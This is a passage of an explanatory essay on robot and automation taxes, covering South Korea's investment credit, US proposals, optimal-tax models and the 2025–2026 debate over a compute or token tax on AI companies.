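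The robot figures cover whole industries, so they do not show whether the large firms that lost credit were the ones that bought fewer robots. The company accounts show how much a firm invested, but not how much of that it spent on robots. Neither source shows whether Korean companies installed the missing robots in factories abroad.

Even so, the study is better evidence than anything the participants had in 2017. It suggests that a government can slow automation, as Gates wanted, with a fairly small change in price. But if firms are even roughly this sensitive to price, a tax of $11,500 a year would stop many more purchases than the savings in Summers's example imply, and it would raise much less money for retraining.

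Withdrawing a subsidy is also different from imposing a tax. If the credit had made firms buy robots that were not worth their full price, Korea lost little by giving up those purchases. A tax would also discourage firms from buying robots that are worth their full price, and Korea's experience provides less evidence about that loss.

The government changed course after business spending on equipment had fallen for two years. For 2020 it temporarily raised the credit to 2 percent for large firms, 5 percent for mid-sized firms and 10 percent for small ones. In 2021 it merged the credit into a broader one that covered most business equipment, with an extra amount for firms that invested more than in previous years. Later governments added much larger credits for technologies they considered strategic, such as semiconductors. Atkinson and Kim still want more, including a basic rate of 10 percent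 for firms of every size.

### Two American campaigns

Jane Kim, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, took up the idea after reading about Gates's proposal. In August 2017 she started a campaign called the Jobs of the Future Fund to explore a statewide tax on employers that replaced workers with machines. The money would have helped workers prepare for other jobs. Californians can put a law to the voters by collecting enough signatures, so Kim did not need the legislature's support. But the campaign never got a measure onto the ballot, and Kim lost the race for mayor in June 2018.

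San Francisco did restrict one kind of robot. In December 2017 the supervisors set a citywide limit of nine on the small delivery robots that start-ups were testing on sidewalks. They could describe these machines easily because they were regulating a single product in a single place, whereas Kim's tax would have had to cover anything from a robot arm to a self-checkout counter.

Bill de Blasio, the mayor of New York, proposed a national tax in September 2019 while running for the Democratic presidential nomination. Large companies that eliminated jobs through automation without offering the workers adequate new ones would have had to pay five years of payroll tax at once for each lost job. He also wanted to end tax breaks for investments in automation and create a federal agency to oversee automation that displaced workers.

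For a $50,000 job, five years of payroll tax is $38,250, counting both the employer's and the worker's halves. If the replacement robot costs $30,000 a year, the company saves $23,825 a year before corporate tax, so it would recover the charge in about 19 months. The plan would have delayed many such purchases without preventing them, and it would have raised money for the government when the displaced worker most needed help.

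De Blasio's plan would have taxed lost jobs, so the government would have had to decide why each job disappeared rather than define a robot. Suppose a bank closes 50 branches because customers have moved to its app. The bank could say that it automated nothing and closed the branches because they had too few visitors. It could also wait for tellers to retire and not replace them. De Blasio left the race two weeks after publishing the plan, with almost no support in the polls, so nobody had to work out the details.

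Andrew Yang, the candidate who talked most about automation, instead proposed a 10 percent value-added tax to help pay every adult $1,000 a month. That tax applies whether people or machines do the work, so Yang could promise to collect some of the gains from automation without asking officials to identify the machines. He stayed in the race until February 2020 and attracted far more attention than de Blasio, but Congress did not take up his plan either.

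### Congress made machines cheaper

Congress moved in the opposite direction. In December 2017, ten months after Gates's interview, it cut the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent and let firms deduct the full cost of most equipment immediately. Before that, firms could deduct half the cost at once and had to spread the rest over several years. Under the 2017 law, the immediate deduction was to shrink by 20 percentage points a year from 2023, but in July 2025 Congress restored it in full and made it permanent.

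The table shows the deduction for a $100,000 machine with a five-year life, assuming that a firm can also deduct a fifth of the remaining cost in the first year.

| When the firm bought the machine | Share it could deduct at once | Total first-year deduction |
|---|---|---|
| January to late September 2017 | 50% | $60,000 |
| Late September 2017 to 2022 | 100% | $100,000 |
| 2023 | 80% | $84,000 |
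| 2024 | 60% | $68,000 |
| January 1 to 19, 2025 | 40% | $52,000 |
| Since January 20, 2025 | 100% | $100,000 |

The value of a deduction depends on the tax rate as well as its size. In early 2017, the $60,000 deduction saved a firm $21,000 in first-year tax at the 35 percent rate. In 2018, the $100,000 deduction saved the same amount because the rate had fallen to 21 percent. The lower rate also let the firm keep more of what the machine earned.

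House Republicans had proposed full expensing in June 2016 to increase investment and wages, well before Gates's interview, so Congress was not responding to him. But the change widened the gap he complained about, because an employer still owed payroll tax on a worker and now paid less tax on the profit from a machine. Anyone who wanted a robot tax after 2017 had to persuade Congress to reverse a policy it had just adopted.

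### Which explanation fits?

The difficulty of defining robots does not explain the European vote, although it was certainly a problem for anyone drafting a tax and is the explanation critics such as Summers would expect. The European Parliament passed *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) without the robot tax, but members still used the resolution to ask the Commission to write a common definition of smart robots. They suggested that such a robot should gain autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data, adapt its behavior to its surroundings and have at least a minor physical form, with learning from experience as an optional criterion.

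This definition was meant for liability law and would have worked badly for a tax. A welding arm that repeats the same movement all day may not adapt enough to qualify, although it can replace a welder. Accounting software might not qualify either, because it has no body. Members were voting only on whether to examine a tax, so they could have asked the Commission to consider a better definition as well.

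South Korea did have a workable list of automation equipment, because officials had to decide what qualified for the credit. Braun includes a table of the eligible goods. In principle, a government could use the same list to tax the equipment. But firms would then have the opposite incentive. A manufacturer that argues its conveyor belt is automation equipment to get the credit would argue that it isn't to avoid the tax.

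Low unemployment is a better explanation for the failure of the American campaigns than for the European vote. The US unemployment rate was 3.5 percent in September 2019, the lowest in about 50 years, when de Blasio warned that machines were taking people's jobs. The EU rate was about 8 percent when the Parliament voted, and higher in the countries that used the euro. European politicians had reason to worry about unemployment, but robots were not its main cause.

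High unemployment alone did not revive the idea during the pandemic. US unemployment rose to almost 15 percent in April 2020 because businesses had closed, and a robot tax would not have reopened them. In 2021 and 2022 many employers could not find enough staff, which weakened the case for a tax meant to protect jobs. A restaurant that could not hire a cashier, for example, might install ordering screens without replacing anyone.

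The evidence that industry opposition stalled the robot tax is mostly circumstantial. Manufacturers publicly opposed the tax, and the margin in Europe was 14 votes, so lobbying a few members could have changed the result. But the vote closely followed party lines, with parties that usually oppose new taxes on business opposing this one too, so lobbying is not needed to explain it. In the United States, Kim's and de Blasio's plans failed before industry had much reason to spend money fighting them.

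Fear of losing investment fits more of what governments did. South Korea raised its credit again when equipment spending fell, and Congress made investment cheaper in 2017 and 2025, when unemployment was only a little over 4 percent. Even lawmakers who doubted that robots were good for every worker had reason to oppose a robot tax if they worried that making equipment more expensive would send factories and jobs abroad.

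This fear also explains why nobody wanted to go first. A country that taxes robots on its own risks losing factories to its neighbors, but countries can reduce that risk by acting together. Kato and Loebbing (2023) study this problem in *Tax Competition for Automation Capital*, using a model in which two governments compete for capital and machines in one sector can do everything workers do. The EU was better placed than any single country to coordinate a tax, but its members would still have competed with the United States and China. They also had good reasons to compete with each other. A Slovak government trying to attract a car plant from Germany would have had little interest in making that plant's robots more expensive.

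The Korean study gives some support to this worry, because robot purchases fell after a small increase in cost. But it does not show that factories left. A Korean firm that buys fewer robots may keep its old machines, hire more people or invest in something else, and Braun's results suggest that some firms did each of these. Governments acted on the risk that factories would leave, although the evidence does not measure that risk.

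Supporters also made the European vote harder to win by presenting the tax together with a basic income. The two ideas were in separate clauses, but members debated them together and gave them almost the same number of votes, 288 for the tax and 286 for the clause with the basic income. A member who was willing to consider a fee on robots but thought a basic income absurd had a reason to distrust the whole package. Agence Europe's headline, *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*, did not mention the tax.

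## Is there an economic case for taxing robots?

Standard economic advice is to keep taxes on equipment low and help displaced workers in other ways, and Congress followed it when it made machines cheaper to buy. Economists have made two main arguments against that advice. The first is that existing taxes may lead firms to automate jobs that people could do almost as cheaply. The second is that a robot tax may help low-paid workers whom the income tax cannot single out.

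### How heavily does the government tax workers and machines?

Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, summarized the first argument in 2026 by saying that a firm with 1,000 workers pays more tax than a firm with 1,000 machines. If each worker earns $50,000, the workers and their employer together pay about $11.5 million a year in federal payroll and income tax. A firm that spends the same total, about $54 million, on machines owes no payroll tax on them.

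However, some of that $54 million pays the people who build and maintain the machines. If American workers receive half of it, the government collects about $5.7 million from them, which closes half the gap. Much less of the gap closes if the firm imports its robots or buys software from a company with few employees. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) defines a robot tax as one that removes the gap by bringing the rate on automated labor close to the rate on human labor.

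Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated the gap for the whole economy in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020). The effective tax rate on labor is the share of an employer's spending on a worker that doesn't benefit the worker. They combined the 15.3 percent payroll tax with an average income tax of about 10 percent for people outside the top 5 percent of earners. They also assumed that workers value a dollar of health insurance and other benefits at 65 cents. This gave a labor tax rate of 25.5 percent, or 33.5 percent counting the public benefits that people give up when they take a job.

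For machines, the effective rate compares what an investment earns with what investors keep. If a machine has to earn 5 percent for investors to receive 4 percent, the effective rate is 20 percent. The answer depends on who buys the machine and how they pay for it:

- A corporation that raises the money by selling shares owes no net corporate tax on the normal return if it can deduct the full price at once. Its shareholders still owe tax on dividends and capital gains, which Acemoglu and colleagues put at about 12 percent on average in 2011.
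- A partnership that uses its owners' money owes nothing on the normal return.
- A corporation that borrows can deduct the interest as well as the price. Bondholders pay about 16.8 percent tax on the interest, but the deduction saves the corporation about 17.5 percent, so the government slightly subsidizes the machine.

Averaged over all these cases, the rate on equipment and software was about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax law. More generous deductions account for about half of the decline before 2017. Congress has since made full expensing permanent, so the 5 percent estimate is the best guide to current law.

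### What rates would be better?

A tax does less damage when the supply of the thing taxed barely responds to it. Economists call the size of this response the elasticity of supply. Acemoglu and colleagues used 0.65 for capital and 0.7 for labor, meaning that people work 0.7 percent more when their take-home pay rises by 1 percent. They also assumed that firms employ too few people even without taxes. Workers who lose a job typically earn about 15 percent less afterward, which suggests that the job was worth more to them than the alternative.

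Their formulas for the best tax rates on capital (K) and labor (L) are:

K / (1 − K) = m / 0.65

L / (1 − L) = m / 0.7 − 0.15 × (1 − m)

Here m rises with the government's need for money, and their results imply that it is about 0.236 for the United States. The capital formula then gives 0.363, a tax of 26.65 percent. The labor formula gives 0.337 minus 0.115, or about 0.223, a tax of 18.22 percent. Without the 15 percent adjustment for the labor market, the two tax rates would be nearly equal.

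Moving to these rates would raise the same revenue while cutting the tax on labor by about 7 percentage points, roughly half the payroll tax. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that employment would rise by 4 percent. The price of a robot would rise fairly modestly, because much of a robot's yearly cost is wear and tear, and this tax falls only on the return above that. Under the conversion method in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017), a 5 percent tax on the return equals a 1.8 percent tax on the robot's price, and a 26.65 percent tax on the return equals a tax of about 12.5 percent on the price. A robot that costs $30,000 a year would cost about $3,100 more, compared with $11,500 more under Gates's original proposal.

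This is a case for reforming ordinary taxes. Once both rates are right, Acemoglu and colleagues would not tax automation. They recommend an automation tax only if politicians will not change those rates enough.

They justify that second-best tax by pointing to what they call "so-so" automation, which saves firms very little. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 a year and costs her employer $53,825 with payroll tax. If the firm replaces her with a robot that costs $53,000 a year, it saves $825. If she stays out of work, the government loses about $11,500 in taxes, and she loses her wage. Stopping this purchase would hardly reduce the economy's productivity.

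They estimate that the best automation tax, with other taxes unchanged, is 10.15 percent. A firm would then automate a job only if doing so cut the cost by more than 10.15 percent, so a robot replacing this worker would have to cost less than about $48,400. The tax would not apply to work that machines already do far more cheaply than people. Under Gates's proposal, the owner would have paid $11,500 whether the robot cost $26,900 or $53,000.

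| Policy | Tax on capital | Tax on labor | Automation tax | Change in employment | Labor share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US system in the 2010s | 10.0% | 25.5% | None | None | 56.0% |
| Best rates on capital and labor | 26.7% | 18.2% | None | +4.0% | 56.8% |
| Automation tax alone | 10.0% | 25.5% | 10.2% | +1.1% | 57.9% |
| Automation tax and lower capital tax | 8.4% | 25.5% | 12.9% | +1.6% | 58.4% |
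| Automation tax and lower labor tax | 10.0% | 24.9% | 13.1% | +2.0% | 58.5% |

It can make sense to lower the tax on capital while taxing automation, because adding equipment in jobs that machines already do makes the remaining workers more productive, whereas extending machines to new jobs displaces people. Acemoglu and colleagues criticize the tax cuts on capital between 2000 and the mid-2010s for the same reason. They estimate that those cuts cost about $163,000 per job created, and that a payroll tax cut of the same total size would have cost about $46,000 per job.

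Nobody knows how to collect the automation tax in practice. Lawrence Katz, a Harvard economist who commented on the study, doubted that a tax office could tell which investments are so-so. Driverless trucks, for example, could replace many drivers for a small saving, but they could also make long-distance transport so cheap that farmers could sell perishable food in new markets, which would create other jobs. Eric Zwick, who also commented on the study, pointed out that consultants already help firms relabel parts of buildings as equipment to deduct the cost sooner. He was confident that an automation tax would create more work for accountants.

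### Is the gap real?

Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks the comparison of 25 percent with 5 percent is wrong. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (2026), he argues that expensing only changes when a firm pays tax, and that the low estimate for machines comes largely from mishandling this timing. Zwick had a similar worry, because the study calculated the average corporate tax rate from actual tax payments, which fall temporarily when firms take deductions early.

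This is a fair criticism of the estimate for the 2010s, but it does not explain the 5 percent. With full expensing, the corporate tax rate no longer affects the normal return on a machine that shareholders pay for, so an error in that rate makes no difference. If a corporation borrows to buy the machine, correcting the error would widen the gap. If the deduction for interest saves the firm 21 percent instead of 17.5 percent, the small subsidy grows to about 4 percent.

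Michel also compares broader measures. The corporate tax takes 21 percent of profits, and shareholders can owe up to 23.8 percent on what remains, for a combined top rate of about 40 percent. He cites estimates that the average tax rate on investment is between the mid-20s and the mid-30s, while the Treasury puts the average federal tax rate on labor at 17 percent.

These figures can all be correct because they cover different investments. The corporate tax takes nothing on balance from a $100,000 machine that earns only the normal return of 10 percent. If the machine brings in $150,000 after a year, the tax takes $8,400 net of the value of the early deduction, or about 17 percent of the $50,000 profit. Michel is right that existing taxes would capture part of the rents of a very successful AI company, but the so-so machines that Acemoglu and colleagues worry about earn no rent.

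Michel's strongest argument is that workers bear payroll tax through lower wages, so the tax does not make them more expensive to employ. That would weaken Gates's and Etzioni's argument that payroll tax can make a $52,000 robot cheaper than a $50,000 worker. If the employer's half of the tax has lowered the worker's salary by its full amount, abolishing that half would raise her pay to $53,825, and the firm would still choose the robot.

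But this answer is complete only if people work just as much when their take-home pay falls. Michel acknowledges that the tax changes workers' behavior. Acemoglu and colleagues also allow wages to adjust and still find too little employment, because some people respond to lower pay by working less. Employers also cannot pass the tax on to workers who already earn the minimum wage.

The more serious uncertainty is how much investment would fall if the government raised taxes on capital. Acemoglu and colleagues relied on studies of wealth taxes in Europe, which find elasticities of 0.2 to 0.65 over four to eight years. Robert Hall of Stanford called a value below 1 extremely low, and Katz worried that capital could easily leave the country. Zwick cited estimates of 6 to 14 from an earlier round of faster deductions. But firms had reason to hurry their purchases before those deductions expired,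 so the estimates probably overstate the permanent response.

Under the formulas above, the US rates of the 2010s would be about right if the elasticity were 2.8 instead of 0.65, and the 5 percent rate on machines would be right if it were about 6. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that their estimated gains roughly halved when they assumed that the market for capital works as badly as the market for labor. The argument that the United States taxes capital too lightly relative to labor is reasonable, but the 27 percent target is much less certain than the gap between taxes on the two.

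Critics add that workers would suffer if firms bought less equipment. ITIF (2020) argued that higher taxes on machinery, which an MIT project had recommended, would significantly lower wage growth. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* notes that supermarket staff can do other useful work once machines take over the checkout. The evidence on faster tax deductions for equipment is mixed. One study found that counties with more firms able to use them gained 2 percent more employment but no increase in wages. Another found that firms buying more equipment hired more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones.

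A government that accepts the argument could raise taxes on capital, cut taxes on labor or do both. According to Leddy, in *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert*, the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, lists a higher corporate tax rate and fewer tax breaks for investment among its options. It considers such reforms simpler and more durable than a special tax on AI. But a higher corporate rate alone would not discourage so-so automation while full expensing is in place. To do that, Congress would have to limit expensing as well.

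### Why economists usually leave production alone

The standard argument against a robot tax comes from a 1971 theorem by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. Under the theorem, a government should not tax intermediate inputs, which include robots, even if it has to use harmful taxes to raise money.

The proof starts by supposing that a robot tax has made production less efficient. The government could abolish it and adjust the taxes on wages and consumer goods until every household had the same take-home pay and faced the same shop prices as before. Households would work and spend as they did before, but firms would produce more with the same resources. The government could give the extra output to anyone it liked, so the system with the robot tax cannot have been the best one.

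The theorem assumes that markets are competitive and that the government taxes away any pure profits. It also assumes that firms don't harm or benefit others in ways that prices don't reflect, which rules out Shiller's argument about the communities that suffer from job loss. The most important assumption here is that the government can set a separate tax on every good and every kind of work. It could then help welders by cutting the tax on welding, without taxing robots.

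In practice, income taxes depend on how much people earn, and two people who each earn $40,000 generally owe the same whatever their jobs. The US tax form does ask for an occupation, but people would describe their jobs differently if the answer changed their tax bill.

This restriction alone does not justify a robot tax. In 1976 Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed that production should still be efficient if workers differ only in how much of the same work they do in an hour. In that case, taxing machines would not change one worker's pay relative to another's. But in 1999 Hisahiro Naito showed that the result can fail when workers do different kinds of work. Robots often replace people in routine jobs, such as operating a machine, and make people in other jobs more productive. A robot tax can therefore raise routine workers' pay relative to everyone else's.

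### How a robot tax helps with redistribution

Suppose a machine operator earns $20 an hour and an engineer earns $40. The operator works 2,000 hours a year and earns $40,000. The government wants to give money to people like him, but it sees only annual income. If it pays a generous benefit to everyone who earns $40,000, the engineer can cut her hours to 1,000 and collect it too. To prevent this, the government has to keep the benefit smaller than it would like.

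Now suppose the government taxes robots at 5 percent. In Rebelo and colleagues' simplest model, robots and operators can do the same tasks, so an operator's hourly wage equals the hourly cost of using a robot, which rises to $21. Firms use fewer robots for each engineer, which lowers her hourly wage to about $37.94. She would now have to work 1,107 hours to earn as much as the operator, so matching his income is less attractive and the government can pay him a larger benefit.

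The table applies their wage formulas to this example. It assumes that there are equal numbers of operators and engineers, that each works 2,000 hours, and that engineers and other non-routine workers receive 48 percent of the value of production, as in their US estimate.

| Tax on robots | Operator's hourly wage | Engineer's hourly wage | Hours the engineer needs to match the operator's income | Output lost per operator and engineer |
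|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20.00 | $40.00 | 1,000 | $0 |
| 5% | $21.00 | $37.94 | 1,107 | $200 |
| 10% | $22.00 | $36.08 | 1,220 | $740 |
| 20% | $24.00 | $32.83 | 1,462 | $2,480 |

With the 5 percent tax, the operator gains $2,000 a year, the engineer loses about $4,100 and the government collects about $1,900. The remaining $200 is lost output. Doubling the tax doubles the operator's gain but more than triples the lost output, because a higher tax stops firms from buying robots that would have saved them more money. The best tax in these models is therefore above zero but usually small.

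The example probably exaggerates the effect on wages. Few robots can do everything an operator does, so an operator's pay would not normally rise by the full amount of the tax.

### How large a tax do the models support?

Rebelo and colleagues built a larger model to estimate the best tax for the United States. In it, people choose routine or non-routine work when they enter the labor force and cannot switch during their four decades of work. The price of robots falls steadily. The government can use any income tax schedule and a tax on robots, and it weighs everyone's welfare equally.

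The best robot tax is 5.1 percent for the decade starting in 2018, 2.2 percent for the next decade, 0.6 percent for the one after that, and zero from then on. Taxes on capital already act like a 1.8 percent robot tax, so the government would need to add little more than 3 percentage points at first. From 2038, the best rate is lower than the 1.8 percent that firms already effectively pay.

The tax is temporary because older workers have already chosen their occupations. A machine operator in his fifties cannot easily become an engineer, so helping him does not change what he does. Young people can still choose, and if the government promises generous support to routine workers, fewer of them will take up the non-routine jobs where they would be more productive. Once the older generation has retired, the best policy relies on young people moving into better-paid work, and taxing robots no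 longer helps.

Governments would find it hard to keep to this plan. Rebelo and colleagues also calculated that the best policy for a government starting in 1988 would have been to tax robots at 9.1 percent at first and drop the tax by 2018. But a government making a new plan in 2018 would set the tax at 5.1 percent, because a generation of routine workers could no longer retrain. Each new government has a similar reason to bring the tax back, and young people who expect this have less reason to avoid routine work.

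The overall benefit is small, equivalent to raising everyone's consumption by 0.21 percent, but older routine workers gain as much as 2.2 percent and older non-routine workers lose about the same. If robot prices fell as fast as computer prices did between 1995 and 2015, the tax would start slightly higher, at 5.7 percent, but fall to 0.2 percent after a decade, because with cheaper robots a tax wastes more output and there are fewer hours of routine work left to protect.

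*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion with fewer assumptions about the economy. It allows for many kinds of households and does not specify in detail how robots and workers combine in production. Instead, its formulas use existing income taxes and evidence on how much robots change wages at different income levels. According to MIT's summary, the best tax is between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value. Werning said they had not known what to expect, since the model contained everything needed to produce a large tax.

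They also show that the best robot tax may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality increases. This can happen because the best rate depends on how much one more robot changes relative wages and how much the tax reduces output. When inequality is severe but a robot tax would do little to reduce it, the government does better to use the income tax.

Uwe Thuemmel's *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2018) divides workers into routine workers, non-routine cognitive workers such as engineers, and non-routine manual workers such as cleaners. Pay also varies within each group. A robot tax helps routine workers, many of whom earn middling wages, but it can hurt cleaners who earn less. A government that cares most about the poorest workers could therefore have reason to subsidize robots. Rebelo and colleagues report that Thuemmel's numerical results for the United States are broadly consistent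 with their own.

The tax on a $100,000 robot would be $5,100 at Rebelo and colleagues' initial rate and between $1,000 and $3,700 in Costinot and Werning's range. These are one-time charges, about the size of South Korea's cut to its tax credit. None of these models supports an annual charge as large as the one Gates proposed, and Rebelo and colleagues also reject his main reason for it. In their model, automation increases total tax revenue, so the government does not need a robot tax to replace the taxes it collected on lost wages.

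### What do the models leave out?

The redistribution models assume that anyone willing to work at the going wage can find a job, so they leave out long-term unemployment and the damage to communities that worried Shiller. Including these harms would raise the optimal tax. Foreign competition could lower it. Katz cites French evidence that automation increased employment in industries that compete internationally, but not in others, so a tax meant to protect factory jobs could eliminate some of them.

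The models also assume that a tax office can identify robots. Rebelo and colleagues call anything that replaces routine workers and helps other workers a robot, which would include much software. In their model, the price of robots falls at the same rate whatever the government does, so a tax cannot slow research. Acemoglu and colleagues consider research separately and suggest that past tax breaks may have led companies to develop too much automation and too few tools that help workers do new things, but they do not estimate the size of this effect.

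AI may also replace different workers than robots do. The redistributive case for taxing machines depends on their lowering the pay of people who already earn less. If AI mainly replaces well-paid programmers and analysts, taxing it would raise their pay relative to that of cleaners and care workers. The same argument would then support subsidizing AI, at least until it began to replace lower-paid workers too.

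The largest omission is an economy where machines do nearly all the work. Rebelo and colleagues consider full automation only of routine tasks. In their model, non-routine workers always receive 48 percent of the value of production, however cheap robots become, and young people can always choose non-routine work. When no routine workers are left, the best robot tax is zero because there are no routine wages to raise.

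That result would not apply if machines could do engineering and management as well. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, examine an economy where AI can perform every essential task. They expect workers' share of income to fall sharply and the share going to owners of computers and robots to approach 100 percent. Changing relative wages would then do little for most people, because wages would provide little of anyone's income.

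Ownership of capital would matter much more. On a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything, inequality before redistribution in the United States is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for ownership of public companies. Growiec and colleagues conclude that governments would have to give people a share of the capital, or tax its earnings and pay everyone an income. A tax on robots could help pay for this, but its purpose would be to share the earnings of machines rather than to protect routine workers' pay.

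Their analysis does not produce a best tax rate. They assume that people will keep saving enough to build more computers and robots, so they largely set aside Michel's concern that taxes on capital reduce investment. That concern would still matter in such an economy, since almost all production would depend on machines. But the government would have few other sources of revenue, so it could not follow the usual advice to tax wages instead of machines.

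## How did the idea return as a compute tax by May 2026?

The economic case for relying on capital taxes is strongest if machines can do nearly all work. In 2025 and 2026, executives at leading AI companies warned that their products could soon do much of the work in offices, and some suggested that the government tax their industry. Politicians, investors and economists took up the idea, and by May 2026 the press was calling it a compute tax. The name covered several taxes, and nobody had yet introduced a bill in Congress for any of them.

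### An AI executive suggests a tax on AI

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published on May 28, 2025, he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. He said the response would "involve taxes on people like me, and maybe specifically on the AI companies." He suggested a "token tax," under which the government would collect perhaps 3 percent of the revenue that AI companies earn when people use their models and redistribute it. He acknowledged that this was not in his economic interest.

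Amodei's token tax is a percentage of sales, so no one has to count tokens. In the earlier example of a $60,000 worker replaced by $40,000 of software, it would raise only $1,200 a year, compared with about $14,200 in lost federal tax on her wage. Even if the AI company passed on the whole tax, the firm would save more than $23,000 a year before corporate tax, so the tax would hardly slow automation. The government would also collect it when a worker keeps her job and uses AI to do it better, a case that a robot tax is not meant to cover.

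Axios wrote that the tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advanced as fast as Amodei expected. Raising $1 trillion in one year at 3 percent would take about $33 trillion of sales, roughly the annual output of the US economy. Raising the same amount over ten years would take $3.3 trillion of sales a year.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont used the older name. *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, a report he commissioned from the Senate HELP Committee's minority staff, called on October 6, 2025, for a robot tax on large corporations to help workers harmed by AI. The staff estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. This is weak evidence because they got the number by asking ChatGPT to predict which tasks in federal job descriptions machines could do, and they acknowledged the method's limits. Sanders's Senate office described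 the tax as one on "corporations that replace workers with machines." However, the estimate included 64 percent of accountants and 54 percent of software developers, whose work no factory robot can do.

Eight days later, Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) listed taxes on compute or tokens among nine groups of policy ideas, drawing on work by Korinek and Lockwood. Anthropic said the ideas were not necessarily its positions, but it thought these taxes deserved "serious study" even though they would reduce its revenue. It placed them among policies for a future in which AI has measurably lowered wages and put many people out of work, but it wanted faster permits for data centers and power lines in nearly every scenario.

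Another idea in the paper was a program for workers displaced by automation, starting at about $700 million a year. Amodei's 3 percent tax would raise that much once AI companies' annual sales reached about $23 billion, so it could pay for a modest program long before it could replace much of the tax revenue from wages.

### Taxing AI instead of work

In January 2026, Korinek and Lockwood published their framework for taxing AI. That same month, Amodei made what he called a pragmatic argument to other billionaires. He wrote that if they did not support a good version of higher taxes on AI wealth, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob," according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026).

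Andrew Yang brought the idea to a wider audience in March. He said on CNBC that the government should stop taxing labor and tax AI instead (Angelo, 2026, *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it’s time to ‘stop taxing labor’*). In *Tax the Bots*, Yang credited Amodei with the tax, wanted to spend the money on a basic income, among other things, and expected the tax to preserve millions of jobs. Unlike the value-added tax from his presidential campaign, a tax on AI requires officials to decide what counts as AI, but it can discourage firms from replacing people.

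Yang wrote that at least one AI company was "literally asking for it." This was true of Amodei's remarks, but Anthropic's paper had proposed the tax only for a labor market much worse than the one in March 2026.

Yang's aims would also draw on the same money. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, wanted to end income tax for people earning less than $100,000. They paid about 15 percent of the income tax in 2025, by figures Angelo cites, or roughly $390 billion. Yang's 2020 basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult would cost about $3 trillion a year, more than the whole income tax raises. A government would need far more than a 3 percent token tax to lower taxes on work and pay a basic income.

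OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its own proposals in a 13-page paper on April 6. It suggested higher taxes on top capital gains, corporate income or sustained returns from AI, and "exploring new approaches such as taxes related to automated labor," as quoted in Angelo's *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess* (2026). It also warned that AI could erode the revenue that pays for Social Security and other programs. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as "early and exploratory," and Sam Altman, the chief executive, said some would be good and some bad. According to Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026), many of the proposals were politically implausible unless AI caused severe disruption.

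Altman had long supported a basic income, but he now said he believed in it less and wanted "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else," in remarks quoted by the newsletter writer Nicolle Weeks. Collective ownership fits poorly with a compute tax. If citizens owned a tenth of the country's data centers, a tenth of any tax the owners bore would come out of the citizens' returns.

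John Arnold, a billionaire philanthropist and former energy trader, made a political argument for a compute tax. According to Ginn's *Don't Tax Capital—Or Compute*, he argued that shifting taxes from labor to compute would limit a backlash against AI by giving ordinary voters a benefit they could see. For example, cutting the worker's half of the payroll tax by a tenth would give someone who earns $60,000 an extra $459 a year. A compute tax would have to replace the roughly $90 billion that this cut would cost the government.

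Vance Ginn, an economist who opposes all taxes on capital, replied that people would still pay Arnold's tax through lower wages, higher prices or lower returns on savings. If AI companies raised their prices, some of the $459 would go back to the companies. But some local evidence supports Arnold's political argument. Loudoun County in Virginia was able to reduce the tax burden on residents in 2025 partly because data centers paid so much property tax, according to *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong* (Bunn and Muresiano, 2026). Bunn and Muresiano, who work for the Tax Foundation, oppose a special tax on compute. But they and Ginn also object to special tax breaks for data centers, so a county could collect property tax from data centers, as Loudoun does, without settling whether to tax compute.

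### The Wall Street Journal article

On May 6, 2026, The Wall Street Journal published "What Is a 'Compute Tax' and Why Is the Idea Gaining Traction?" The article reported that a growing number of economists, investors and policy advocates were taking the idea seriously, according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026). It described two versions of the tax, one paid by companies that operate data centers and the other by businesses and consumers according to the number of tokens they use.

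Korinek told the Journal that only "very select circles" had discussed a compute tax six months earlier, but that it had become "much more mainstream in the last three months." Yang's television appearance and OpenAI's paper both came during those three months. A week before the Journal's article, Bloomberg's editorial *Taxing Artificial Intelligence Would Be a Big Mistake* (2026) opposed new taxes on AI but also described them as "gaining support."

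The idea attracted more attention than agreement. Yang supported the tax in the article, saying that the biggest AI companies paid far too little compared with the value they would generate and absorb. He wanted the revenue to go directly to people instead of into the general budget. Michel also quotes Simon Johnson, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, who saw the tax as a way to slow automation and called it "a sensible policy lever to consider." Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, leaves out "to consider," which makes Johnson's support sound firmer than it was.

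The other economists in the article were more doubtful. Korinek himself said the tax would raise only "a little bit of money," according to Albrecht. Pascual Restrepo, who had helped Acemoglu estimate the best automation tax, objected that a compute tax would also make useful applications such as drug discovery more expensive. Brynjolfsson preferred to correct the gap between taxes on workers and taxes on machines.

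### One name for several taxes

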